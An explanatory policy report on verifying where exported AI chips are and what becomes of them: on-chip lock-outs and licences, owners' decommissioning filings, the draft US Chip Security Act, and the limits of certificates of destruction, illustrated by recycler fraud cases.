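With manual reporting, a captain could give a false position. Similarly, a chip's owner could say that it is still in its rack when the rack is empty. Fisheries inspectors can check a vessel when it eventually comes into port, but a chip can stay out of sight for the rest of its working life.

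### Lock-outs and operating licences

Under all these rules, a missed deadline leads to questions, whereas a lock-out stops or slows the chip itself. IAPS describes a full lock-out, which disables a chip whose location nobody can verify, and a milder one, which might only slow the chip's links to other chips until the owner resolves the matter.

Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that a regulator can't rely on sending an "off" command to a missing chip, because no signal will reliably reach it if its holder has shielded it and kept it off the internet. His design therefore works like a dead-man's switch. The chip needs regular permission to keep running and stops if that permission doesn't arrive.

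CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposed a similar arrangement under the name "operating licence". O'Gara and colleagues call it offline licensing. It has a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock some features of their processors. These licences are digital files and have nothing to do with the export licences that BIS issues. In Petrie's version, a renewal goes as follows:

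1. A security circuit on the chip generates a new random number and sends it to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authorizer decides whether the chip may continue. If so, it signs a licence that works only for that number.
3. The circuit checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built into the hardware.
4. If the licence is genuine, the circuit adds a fixed amount to the chip's usage allowance.
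5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the circuit blocks an essential function, and the chip can't compute properly until it receives another licence.

The authorizer has to demand a location attestation at the second step, because otherwise a smuggler could keep renewing by passing along the random numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists location among the reports a regulator could require before renewing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a variant in which chips send in certificates and lose some functions if they don't get confirmation of receipt in time.

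Many designs also need a trustworthy clock. Without one, an owner could collect a year's worth of licences in advance, sell the chip, and let the buyer use them one after another. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a real-time clock on the chip so that licences can have an expiry date. The clock would have to keep running while the chip was unplugged, and resist attempts to slow it by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply.

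Petrie limits each licence by operations instead of time, so a licence has no expiry date, and a chip that sits idle with the power on keeps its allowance. But the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a smuggler who unplugged a chip to move it would need a new licence before the chip could compute again.

A secure lock-out would make a silent chip useless wherever it was, but would not reveal its location. That might be enough for a regulator who mainly wants to stop forbidden computing. The lock-out would not help find the smugglers or recover the hardware.

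### Leases instead of permanent locks

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much the design of the lock-out matters. It proposes putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package and a private 5G cell at each approved site, run by a licensed carrier rather than the chip's owner. The verifier sends challenges through the cell and times the replies. A chip that passes receives a signed "lease" to compute for a short time. If it misses a round, or someone cuts the radio link, the lease runs out and the chip halts until it passes again.

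An earlier proposal, *PowerCATS*, would have erased the chip's key after a failed check, permanently disabling the chip. But the *5G CATS* time limit rejects about one honest reply in 1,000. When the researchers replayed 1,000 simulated rounds for each of 20 honest chips, a permanent lock disabled 11 of them. With leases, no honest chip stopped for more than one round.

A lease alone would let a cheat keep computing between failures, so the verifier also counts misses and flags any chip with nine or more in its last 1,000 rounds. If honest misses are independent, the chance of flagging an honest chip is about one in a million per 1,000 rounds. In the replay, this rule flagged no honest chips and caught all 20 chips whose signals travelled through an extra 100 km of fibre. It would also catch a chip that answered only every third check, which a rule requiring three misses in a row would never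 do.

These are simulations of one chip in an otherwise empty cell, with thresholds fitted to the same data. Twenty chips are also far too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of one in a million, as the researchers acknowledge.

The length of the lease also matters, and the proposal doesn't specify it. Suppose 10,000 chips are training one model in lockstep. If each chip misses one round in 1,000 and a lease covers only one round, about ten chips will halt in every round, and the whole job will stall almost continuously. If a lease lapses only after three consecutive misses, independent misses would stop the job about once in 100,000 rounds. But a diverted chip could also keep running for longer.

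### What a lock-out costs

A lock-out may first hurt honest customers during an outage. If a site of 2,000 chips lost contact for four days and its licences lasted three, it would lose a day of work, worth $96,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with new ones delivered in an emergency by satellite link or on storage devices carried to the site. Longer licences also give a thief more time to use a stolen chip, if it stays powered.

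The authorizer becomes a single point of failure for every chip it licenses. An attacker who destroyed all copies of its signing keys would disable the chips permanently, and one who stole them could issue unlimited licences. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign.

Air-gapped sites can't renew licences over a network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that somebody could carry the random numbers out on a drive and bring the licences back. But a drive that takes hours to arrive can't support a location check that depends on millisecond timing. The regulator would have to renew the licence without knowing where the chip was, or refuse and shut down a lawful user.

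Customers may also distrust a chip that somebody else can stop. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed so that the government could listen to encrypted calls. Worries about privacy and security flaws kept it from wide adoption. A lock-out gives a government power over foreign companies' computers, even without reading anyone's data. The proposed Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, bars kill switches. IAPS would let chips slow down or switch off automatically only after thorough tests of the location system's accuracy and security.

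A lock-out is only as reliable as the chip's resistance to tampering. A firmware update may be able to add licences to existing chips, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers such a lock very unlikely to withstand tampering by a state. CNAS thinks leading firms could build adequate security into new chips in 18 months to four years. In the meantime, it suggests using hardware that reveals tampering, combined with occasional inspections.

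Petrie proposes scattering thousands of security circuits across each chip to make tampering harder. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic beside them. He aims to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking chips in large numbers, and treats stopping an open attack by a state as a more ambitious goal. This is only a proposed design, and chips already in use don't have the circuits.

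If someone did break the lock, the verifier could not detect this directly, because neither a locked chip in a warehouse nor an unlocked one training a model in a shielded building would respond.

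## Decommissioning filings: what an owner's declaration adds

The owner usually knows why a chip has gone silent. In a decommissioning filing, the owner declares that the chip has left service and states why it left and what became of it. This gives the verifier a specific claim to check, which a missed deadline alone does not. For example, if the owner of the 200 silent chips declares that they are in a warehouse in Penang, the verifier can phone the warehouse.

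A false declaration is also easier to punish than a failure to attest. An owner whose chips stop attesting can blame a faulty router, and a prosecutor who doubts this has to prove where the chips went. If the owner has declared that the chips are in a particular warehouse, the prosecutor only has to show that they were never there and that the owner knew it. US export rules already forbid false statements to BIS, and wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

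### What the owner should declare

No regulator seems to have published a form for retired AI chips. A useful one could be short:

| Field | What the owner enters | What the verifier can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Serial number of every chip and of the server that held it | The chip registry |
| Last attestation | Date and time of the last successful reply | The verifier's own log |
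| Date and reason | When the chip left service, and a reason from a fixed list | Outage records and other filings from the site |
| Present custodian | Legal name and contact details of whoever physically holds the chip | A matching statement from the custodian |
| Next place | Street address and expected arrival date | Shipping records or a visit |
| Supporting document | Repair ticket, warehouse receipt, invoice or certificate of destruction | The company that issued it |

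Serial numbers matter because an owner who declares only that 200 chips were scrapped could shred 200 broken ones and sell 200 working ones. If the form asks for serial numbers, the owner has to list the working chips as destroyed to hide the sale, and no honest buyer could enrol them afterwards. That makes them hard to sell legally, but it won't deter a smuggler's customer who never meant to enrol them.

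The verifier can check an owner's declaration against its own record of when the chip last attested, which makes some false declarations easy to spot. If the owner says a chip was shredded on 3 May but it attested on 12 May, the declaration is wrong. Owners with thousands of chips will also get some dates wrong by accident, so the verifier should ask about a mismatch before accusing the owner of lying.

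If owners choose from a fixed list of reasons for decommissioning chips, the verifier can compare their filings. In the few fleets with published records, operators replaced roughly 1% or less of their chips each year. An owner of 2,000 chips who reports 100 failures in a year is claiming about five times that rate. A bad batch could explain the difference, but the verifier should ask to see the broken boards.

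The form has a separate entry for the custodian because the owner may never have handled the chip. A leasing company can own chips that a cloud provider runs in a third company's building.

Some of the details a filing should include depend on why the chip was decommissioned. If the owner reports scrapping it, the filing should state whether the chip itself was destroyed or only the data on its server was wiped, and who took away the remains. If the chip went back to the manufacturer, the filing should give its replacement's serial number so that the registry can link the two chips.

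A storage filing needs the address, the name of whoever controls access, and the date when the owner expects to use the chip again. It should lapse after a set period, perhaps six months, unless the owner renews it. Otherwise a chip stored in 2026 would still count as explained in 2031.

An owner moving chips to an air-gapped site should name the site's operator, give the reason for the isolation and state who may inspect the chips. Before the chips go behind the air gap, the owner could also connect them at the new site and have each one answer a final challenge. A quick enough reply would show that the chip was near the declared address that day, but not that it stayed there.

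A resale filing should name the buyer, the address, the intended use and any required export authorization. The buyer should then file an acceptance listing the same serial numbers. If the seller stays responsible until the acceptance arrives, someone is always accountable for a chip that goes missing between owners.

### Notice before the silence or an explanation after it

Most chips that leave service for good do so on a schedule. In the illustrative registry of 10,000 chips with five-year working lives, about 2,000 would retire each year and about 45 would fail. Owners could therefore give advance notice of nearly 98% of these permanent exits. If they all did, it would be fairly rare for a chip to stop attesting for good without notice, and the verifier could investigate each case.

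Advance notice also lets the verifier act while the chips still work, by requesting a final attestation on the last day or sending an inspector while they are still in their racks. It makes the owner commit to an explanation early, whereas an owner who explains only after the chips stop attesting can wait for the verifier's first email, see what the verifier already knows, and fit the explanation to it.

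A smuggler can also file a decommissioning notice. Somebody who plans to divert 200 chips on 1 June could declare in May that the chips will be retired that day, and a verifier who switched off the alarm in response would have helped the diversion. A notice should therefore replace the old deadline with a new one, some date in June by which the verifier should have an attestation from the next site, a confirmation from the warehouse or a certificate from the disposition firm.

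Owners can't give advance notice of faults such as a burnt-out memory module, so they have to explain them afterwards. Under the three-miss rule and seven-day grace period used earlier, the owner would have about ten days to do so. That may be too soon to know whether a chip is beyond repair, so the form should allow an interim answer, such as "sent to the manufacturer", with a date by which the owner will update it.

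Notice is most useful before planned work on a whole site. One filing that lists 2,000 chips and the hours of the shutdown saves the verifier from 2,000 flags.

### What US rules require now

BIS requires nothing quite like this. The closest existing requirement applies to data centres with Data Center Validated End User status, which BIS created in 2024 so that exporters could ship chips to vetted sites without a separate licence for each order. These operators must keep inventory logs but report only twice a year, so if 200 chips left such a site, BIS might not learn of it for almost six months. A timeout of a few days would have flagged the chips long before then.

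Everyone else falls under the general record-keeping rule, 15 CFR 762.2(a). Its list includes export control documents, memoranda, correspondence, contracts, books of account, financial records and other records related to a covered transaction. Inventory logs are not on the list. The rule covers the history of a sale, so an exporter can comply fully without knowing whether the chips are still in their racks a year later.

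Exporters generally have to keep records for five years, which is about the planned life of the chips in the Delta supercomputer. An exporter might therefore lawfully throw away the paperwork for a sale just as the buyer begins to retire the chips.

Some changes do need BIS's approval. A sale to a new user in the same country can be an "in-country transfer" under export law and may require a licence. An owner who breaks that rule is unlikely to report it, and putting chips in storage doesn't transfer them to anyone.

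### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to giving BIS more tools. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (Cotton, 2025) in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Its supporters have since tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for over half a century.

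The House passed its version of that bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). In the Senate, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that a package of amendments would include the Chip Security Act, but that Democrats had voted against opening debate because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. *Chairman Wicker Issues Statement on the NDAA* (Wicker, 2026) blamed the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and listed provisions on chips among those affected.

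The chip measures returned in the autumn, when negotiators worked on a final text. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. On 4 December the final text was still expected within days. The act was therefore very likely to become law, but its final wording could still differ from earlier drafts.

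The most recent detailed draft is from June, when Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered it as an amendment to the House bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Commerce could accept any of four kinds:

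- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements, from a US-headquartered company or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware
- any other method or combination that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern

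The company statements that the draft calls "attestations" are a company's word, not signed replies from chips, and they are the closest thing in the draft to a decommissioning filing. A US-headquartered company that vouches for its chips must show that it keeps secure control of them throughout, including during repair and disposal. An American cloud provider that shreds its own chips in Malaysia, for example, would have to account for their disposal. The draft sets no similar disposal rule for a foreign owner whose chips respond to a landmark server.

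Commerce would have 210 days after enactment to report to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to use, 270 days to propose regulations, and one year to issue the final rule and bring the requirement into force. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, those deadlines would fall on 29 July, 27 September and 31 December 2027. Commerce could also waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if it found that they unduly burdened US competitiveness and if several other conditions held. The requirement seems to cover chips already abroad only when somebody re-exports or transfers them.

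### Would silence trigger a report?

The three drafts of the Chip Security Act differ on what an owner's declaration adds. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who claims no legal experience, quotes the committee's version at length, so readers can compare all three.

| Draft | Mechanisms due after | What somebody must report to BIS | Is the reporting rule compulsory? |
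|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton, May 2025 | 180 days | Credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or has suffered tampering | Yes |
| Committee, March 2026, quoted by Rehman | One year | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern | Yes |
| Huizenga, June 2026 | One year | The same as in March | Only if Commerce includes it in the final rule |

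Under Cotton's draft, an exporter would probably not have had to report a chip just because it stopped replying, since a missing reply is hardly credible information that the chip is in the wrong place. Even if 200 chips had stopped replying, an exporter who learned nothing more could have had nothing to report.

The later wording reverses the burden. A chip that doesn't answer a landmark server has not confirmed anything, so its silence would have to be reported to BIS once the owner had had "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism. Commerce would set the length of this grace period, which is like the one in a timeout. But the whole reporting rule has been optional since June, so under the latest available text, silence has to be reported only if Commerce decides to require it.

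The same wording, read literally, also covers chips that reply too slowly. Chips that are where their owners say they are, like the one in Tokyo, would often fail a cautious distance test. If each failure produced a report, BIS would receive far more reports than it could read, so Commerce would have to define failure more narrowly.

The later drafts cover diversion only to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or one that Commerce adds. Cotton's draft also covered chips that went to the wrong user in any country. If a permitted company in Malaysia quietly sells its chips to a restricted buyer nearby, the later reporting rule might not apply, although the sale could still break other export rules.

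Even a compulsory report would show only that nobody could confirm where a chip was. BIS would need a filing to learn why, and the June draft includes powers that could support one. It would let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require the necessary information from anyone involved in a chip's design, sale, physical security, distribution or licensed transfer, among other activities. Commerce could use that power to require a declaration whenever a chip leaves service. It might have trouble applying the power to a disposition firm, since the list of activities doesn't mention disposal. Rehman objects that the record itself is optional. This is a serious gap, because BIS could not tell which filings were missing without a list of chips.

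The draft's provision on kill switches is weaker than the usual summary suggests. It states that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Commerce therefore has no duty under the act to impose a lock-out, but chipmakers aren't forbidden to build one, and Commerce's other export powers are unchanged. The original 2025 bill, by contrast, directed Commerce to study methods of modifying illegally acquired chips. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

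### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026), the chip industry's main trade group, opposed the act in March. It said its members could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms", and warned that costly and unproven features could undermine trust in American chips.

Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, disagrees. Before the bill's introduction, he told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. In November he added that Nvidia's representatives, in technical discussions about the bill, had said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which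 relays the MIT Technology Review interview, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The remark is one side's memory of a private conversation, but it fits with Nvidia's work on a location check and the existing prototype for the H100.

The industry is also divided. According to NBC News, six companies wrote to congressional leaders in June to support the act, arguing that verification would bring more sales and faster export approvals. This commercial forecast doesn't establish whether the checks would work.

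"Untested" is the best supported of the SIA's three adjectives, because nobody has run a network of landmark servers at the scale the act implies. A basic timed reply is hard to call "infeasible." The June draft also weakens the complaint about on-chip mechanisms, because it lets Commerce accept audits instead and doesn't direct the department to require hardware changes. An air-gapped site could comply through inspections. Rehman points out that the draft calls these audits "periodic" and doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner who knew the date could hide any violations beforehand.

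On security, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers who found a flaw in the mechanism could obtain location data from chips of the same model in sensitive government and military systems. The June draft exempts chips inside the United States and doesn't direct Commerce to require anything that would meaningfully weaken their security. Those provisions would protect less if chipmakers shipped the same firmware to every customer.

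Most of this debate is about whether chips can attest their location. Few participants have discussed what BIS should do about chips that don't, a problem it would face even if the technology worked perfectly.

### When the declarant is the suspect

The owner who files the declaration is also the person most likely to have diverted the chips. A smuggler will file a false declaration that looks like an honest one, so if nobody checks the declarations, the filing requirement mainly identifies disorganized owners who fail to file.

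A rough calculation shows how much checking it would take to change that. Suppose the 200 chips cost $30,000 each and an owner can sell them to a restricted buyer at a 50% markup, for a profit of $3 million. US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $18 million for this $9 million sale. An owner who cared only about money, and expected to keep the profit either way, would lie unless BIS had a better than one-in-six chance of finding out. The risk of prison and of losing future supplies makes lying less attractive, so a large cloud company has good reason to tell the truth. A shell company that plans to dissolve after the sale may never pay a penalty. The prices are assumptions, but the difference between the two kinds of owner doesn't depend on them.

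The European Union has long run a similar system for cars. Under a 2000 directive, an authorised facility issues a certificate of destruction when it takes in an end-of-life vehicle, and member states must require that certificate before removing the vehicle from the register. Every car taken off the road should therefore have either a certificate or an export record, but the European Commission estimated in 2023 that about 3.5 million vehicles a year disappear without a trace. Authorised facilities scrap roughly five to six million a year.

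Authorities lose track of cars in several ways. An unlicensed dismantler can pay more for an old car than an authorised one because it avoids the cost of handling oil, batteries and refrigerants properly. Traders export cars without notifying the registration authority, or describe wrecks as used cars. Some countries have let owners take a vehicle off the register temporarily and then done little to find out what happened to it. Countries have also shared too little registration information, so one may not learn that a car has turned up in another.

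Officials calculate the number of missing cars by subtracting the certificates and known exports from the number of vehicles that have left the registers. Many of the missing cars are probably still being driven lawfully somewhere. Chips that have stopped attesting their location and have no decommissioning filing would be just as mixed a group.

The Commission proposed a replacement for the directive in July 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. The proposal would link vehicle registers with customs systems, require countries to exchange information about why vehicles left their registers, and stop the export of used cars that are not roadworthy. These changes would mostly give officials a second record to compare with what the owner or trader tells them.

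The certificate requirement for cars applies only to owners who say they are scrapping a car, and others can give an explanation that needs less proof. If only destruction required a certificate, a dishonest chip owner would probably choose "stored" or "moved to an air-gapped site" over "destroyed". Every reason on the form should therefore need confirmation from someone other than the owner.

Chips are harder to follow than cars in one way, because a chip can run for years without any paperwork, while a car needs number plates to use public roads. But chips have far fewer owners. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips were in 50 data centres, and a regulator can get to know 50 operators but not millions of motorists.

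Owners also need a reason to finish the paperwork. In the Netherlands, the registered keeper of a car generally owes road tax until the register shows that the car has been sold, exported, scrapped or formally suspended. BIS could create a similar incentive by refusing new export licences to an owner with unexplained chips, and by holding a seller responsible until the buyer has enrolled the chips. If the owner claims to have scrapped them, there is no buyer to confirm it, so the disposition firm has to.

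## Certificates of destruction: what they prove about a chip

The owner of the 200 silent chips might tell the verifier that a disposition firm has scrapped them, and send the firm's certificate of destruction for the 25 servers that held them. The certificate could be genuine even if all 200 chips still work. Firms issue these certificates mainly to assure customers that nobody can recover their data, and a firm can destroy all the data in a server without damaging its AI chips.

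### From the data centre to the shredder

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes a typical disposition contract in an enforcement order, *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022). Morgan Stanley was emptying two data centres, and its contractors were to collect, wipe and resell the equipment and pass on 60–70% of the proceeds. They were also to give the bank an inventory of what they collected, a report on whether they returned, resold or destroyed each device, and certificates for the destroyed ones.

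For the 25 servers, the process would run roughly like this:

1. A driver collects the servers and signs a receipt.
2. Workers at the disposition firm scan the serial number on each server, and often those on its drives, into a database.
3. Technicians test the equipment and sort it into items to resell, items to strip for parts, and scrap.
4. They wipe the drives they can resell and shred the others.
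5. The remaining scrap goes through a shredder and on to a smelter that recovers the metals.
6. The firm sends its reports and certificates to the owner.

The AI chips are by far the most valuable parts of these servers, so what happens to the chips depends largely on the sorting at step 3. Unless the owner has ordered their destruction, the firm will normally try to sell the ones that work. Selling them is legal if the buyer is allowed to have them, and it wastes less than destroying them. In the Morgan Stanley case, the firm that did the wiping issued no certificates for the devices it resold, but recorded in its database that it had wiped them.

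The papers from this process are easy to confuse:

| Paper | Who issues it | What it should establish |
|---|---|---|
| Collection receipt | The driver or haulier | Someone took away the listed servers or pallets |
| Asset report | The disposition firm | The listed equipment arrived, though the AI chips may not have their own entries |
| Disposition report | The disposition firm | The firm returned, resold or destroyed each listed item |
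| Certificate of sanitization | Whoever checked the wipe | Nobody can recover the data on the listed drive |
| Certificate of destruction | The disposition firm | The firm destroyed the listed items, which may be only the drives |
| Certificate of indemnification | The company that takes the goods | That company has the goods and bears the risk of losing them |

Outside auditors check the firms' procedures. R2v3 is the current version of a standard for electronics recyclers from SERI, a non-profit, and independent bodies such as NSF certify firms against it. If a certified firm sends equipment to an uncertified subcontractor for wiping, an independent auditor with approved training must audit the subcontractor every year, unless the subcontractor smelts or incinerates the equipment, according to SERI's *Data Sanitization Audits for Downstream Vendors*. NSF adds that subcontractors who test,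 repair or broker equipment for a certified firm need a quality-management certificate. Another scheme, NAID AAA from the trade association i-SIGMA, focuses on data destruction and includes unannounced audits.

An auditor who visits once a year can confirm that a firm owns a working shredder and keeps proper records, but not that the firm shredded 200 particular chips in May.

### Proof that the data is gone

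These standards grew out of the fear that a stranger would buy an old drive and read the data on it. NIST, the US standards agency, warned in the first edition of its guidelines (2006) that better encryption was forcing attackers to look elsewhere for information, including on discarded drives whose owners thought they had deleted everything.

NIST published the current revision in September 2025. In the public draft of that revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, explain that the concern "revolves around the recorded data rather than the media itself". They describe three ways to remove data:

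- To *clear* a device is to overwrite its data with ordinary commands, which defeats simple attempts at recovery.
- To *purge* it is to make recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, while leaving the device potentially reusable. If the device encrypts everything it stores, deleting the encryption key can achieve this in a fraction of a second.
- To *destroy* it is to make recovery equally infeasible and also leave the device unable to store data.

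Clearing, purging or destroying a server's drives has no effect on its AI chips. The chips have a lot of memory of their own, but it loses its contents when the power goes off, and Chandramouli and Hibbard advise most organizations to concentrate on storage that keeps its contents. An owner who cares only about data therefore has little reason to destroy the chips. R2v3 also focuses on data, which it defines, as quoted in SERI's *Guidance for Developing an R2v3 Data Sanitization Plan*, as private, confidential, licensed or proprietary information on a device or memory component. That definition doesn't cover the ability to train a model.

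A certificate of destruction can identify every hard drive in a server without accounting for the server's chips. In 2017 a contractor gave Morgan Stanley a certificate for the destruction of 61 servers. The bank asked for a new one because its internal rules required the certificate to identify each of the 244 hard drives inside. Those rules were about customer data, so they would have given the bank no reason to ask what happened to any AI chips in the servers.

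The NIST draft recommends a certificate for each piece of media. It should list the manufacturer, model, serial number, method, tool and, if known, the destination. It should also give the name, job title, contact details and signature of whoever checked the result. Most of these fields would suit an AI chip too. But owners may skip the certificate for data of very low confidentiality, and this exemption would presumably cover an AI chip with no stored data.

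Chandramouli and Hibbard also warn that if an organization loses track of its media before they reach the place of destruction, the certificates show only that it dealt with certain items, not all of them. An owner who sends in 180 valid certificates for 200 chips has accounted for only 180 of them. When a University of Michigan department hands over a device without a certificate, the university's disposal office assumes that nobody has wiped it, wipes it and charges the department. A chip registry could likewise assume that a chip works until someone proves otherwise.

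### What has to break

Military property rules come closer to what a chip registry needs because they cover the object rather than the data on it. For items that must lose their military use, a US defence contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines scrap as material from items that are "useless beyond repair, rehabilitation, or restoration". The item's original identity, form, fit and function must all be gone. Accepted methods include cutting, crushing, shredding and melting.

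Applying this test to an AI chip requires deciding which part must be beyond repair. An H100 does its computing on the processor die, a piece of silicon of about 8 square centimetres. The die shares a package with several stacks of memory. Solder holds the package to a board, which supplies power and connects the package to the server.

| What someone destroys | What may survive |
|---|---|
| The server's case, drives and main processors | All eight AI chips, ready for another server |
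| The board under one AI chip | The die and its memory, which a workshop might move to another board |
| The memory in the package | The die, though replacing the memory beside it is very difficult |
| The die | Memory and board parts that may be useful for repairs, but no working AI chip |

Only the last row meets the definition of a scrapped chip, one that nobody can make compute again. The die usually also holds the secret key that identifies the chip, so breaking the die should end both the computing and the attestations.

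A board often fails for reasons that leave the die unharmed, such as a burnt-out power component or a damaged connector. A technician can heat the solder, lift off the chip package and attach it to a working board. Chinese workshops have reportedly done this with Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards to build versions with twice the memory. An H100 package is larger and more complicated, and there is less evidence of how often technicians succeed in moving one.

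Shredding doesn't always destroy a chip, because a machine that cuts scrap into pieces 5 cm wide could leave a die less than 3 cm across whole. Destroying data requires even finer pieces, because a small fragment of a drive can hold readable data, and the NIST draft advises against shredding for all but the least sensitive data. Stopping a chip from computing is easier. A crack right across the die should permanently disable it, and a hydraulic press can make one in seconds.

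### The repair trade in China

Broken AI chips are valuable because people in China are repairing them. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a July Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, quotes two firms in Shenzhen as saying that around a dozen small companies offered such repairs. Both firms work mostly on H100s, which the United States has never allowed companies to sell in China. One repairs up to 500 AI chips a month, and the other can handle up to 200. The larger firm has a test room that can hold 256 servers.

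The repair firms find and fix faults in circuit boards and memory, repair fans and replace broken parts. Nvidia can't legally supply parts or repairs for restricted chips in China, so the firms must get parts elsewhere. Scrapped boards are one plausible source, although the firms didn't say where they get theirs. An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

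The prices suggest otherwise. The larger firm charges $1,400 to $2,800 per repair, while TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* gives a black-market price of $45,000 to $53,000 for an H100. Suppose a buyer has only a one-in-five chance of reviving a dead H100 and pays $2,800 for the attempt whether or not it works. At a resale price of $45,000, the buyer would still break even after paying $6,200 for the dead chip:

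0.2 × $45,000 − $2,800 = $6,200

The one-in-five chance is an assumption, but at any realistic odds the repair trade can pay far more for a dead board than a scrap dealer who buys it for the metal. An honest owner who sends dead boards to a careless disposition firm may therefore unknowingly supply the repair trade.

### When the certificate is false

Apple's dispute with the recycler GEEP Canada is the clearest known case of false certificates. E-Scrap News (2020) reconstructed it from court records. In 2014 GEEP agreed to destroy, within 45 days, every device that Apple sent it and to certify the destruction. From January 2015 to December 2017 Apple sent nearly 532,000 iPhones, over 25,000 iPads and over 19,000 watches, and recorded every serial number.

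Many of the devices Apple sent to GEEP for recycling later turned up on mobile networks in China. ITPro's *Apple recycling partner accused of reselling over 100,000 devices* gives the number as 103,845, or 18% of those sent. According to Apple, GEEP employees moved devices to parts of the plant that the cameras didn't cover, falsified records to account for the missing weight, and labelled outgoing shipments as copper bearings. GEEP then issued certificates of destruction for devices that had been resold. Apple's auditors found two bins of intact watches in one of the areas without cameras.

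GEEP didn't dispute the resale but blamed three "rogue employees", saying that some or all of them had created or altered documents to show destruction that never took place. Apple replied that the three were senior managers. There was no trial, so no court decided who was right. Apple applied to end the case one day before its fifth anniversary, according to AppleInsider's *Apple mysteriously drops $23 million lawsuit against recycler accused of stealing iPhones*, and the court dismissed it in late January 2025.

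Apple caught the resale because it had its own list of serial numbers and the phones went back online. A chip registry could catch a "destroyed" chip the same way if the chip ever attested again. But Apple noted that its count left out devices without a mobile connection, such as some iPads, which it could not detect. A smuggled AI chip behind a firewall would be just as hard to find.

Microsoft had a similar dispute in 2015, when it sued a Phoenix recycler over 70,000 Office key cards that the firm was supposed to destroy but that ended up on the black market. The recycler said it suspected an employee and had called the police. The two companies settled in 2017.

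### When it covers the wrong thing or doesn't exist

At Morgan Stanley, the main problem was that nobody read the paperwork. The bank had hired a moving company with no experience destroying data, on the understanding that a specialist firm would wipe the drives. The SEC found that the movers soon stopped using the specialist and began selling unwiped drives to another company. That company issued certificates of indemnification, in which it stated only that it had taken possession of the devices and assumed the risk of loss. The movers emailed these to the bank and called them certificates of destruction.

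Morgan Stanley could have noticed the problem by reading the indemnification papers, which carried the letterhead of a company it had never approved, but it did not review them. It found out in October 2017, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma wrote that he had bought some of its drives in an online auction and could read the bank's data; most of the drives are still missing.

Morgan Stanley also had no certificates for the equipment from its New York City data centre, and couldn't establish how many devices had been there. It lost track of another 42 devices from its branches. Its only evidence that 8,000 backup tapes had been destroyed was an email, sent 18 months later, stating that they had gone to an incinerator. E-Scrap News put the total cost of these failures at over $163 million in fines and settlements. The bank settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings.

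The bank did closely examine the certificate for the 61 servers. The serial numbers on the replacement certificate didn't match the bank's records, which led to an internal review. Each drive had several serial numbers, and the bank and the movers had recorded different ones. The drives were already in pieces and couldn't be checked again, so the bank had to ask the manufacturers to settle the matter. The certificate turned out to cover the right drives. AI chips could cause the same confusion because the server, the board and the chip's own electronics can each have a different number, so the registry should specify which one counts.

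### When the object never reaches the shredder

The US military destroys surplus equipment that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, a process it calls demilitarization. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the military had sold the public thousands of items that it should have destroyed (GAO 2006). To test the system, GAO investigators bought body armour inserts, two test sets for guided-missile radar and 12 microcircuits from the F-14, a fighter that only one other country, Iran, has flown. In June 2006, undercover investigators posing as contractors also obtained about $1.1 million of sensitive equipment from two warehouses.

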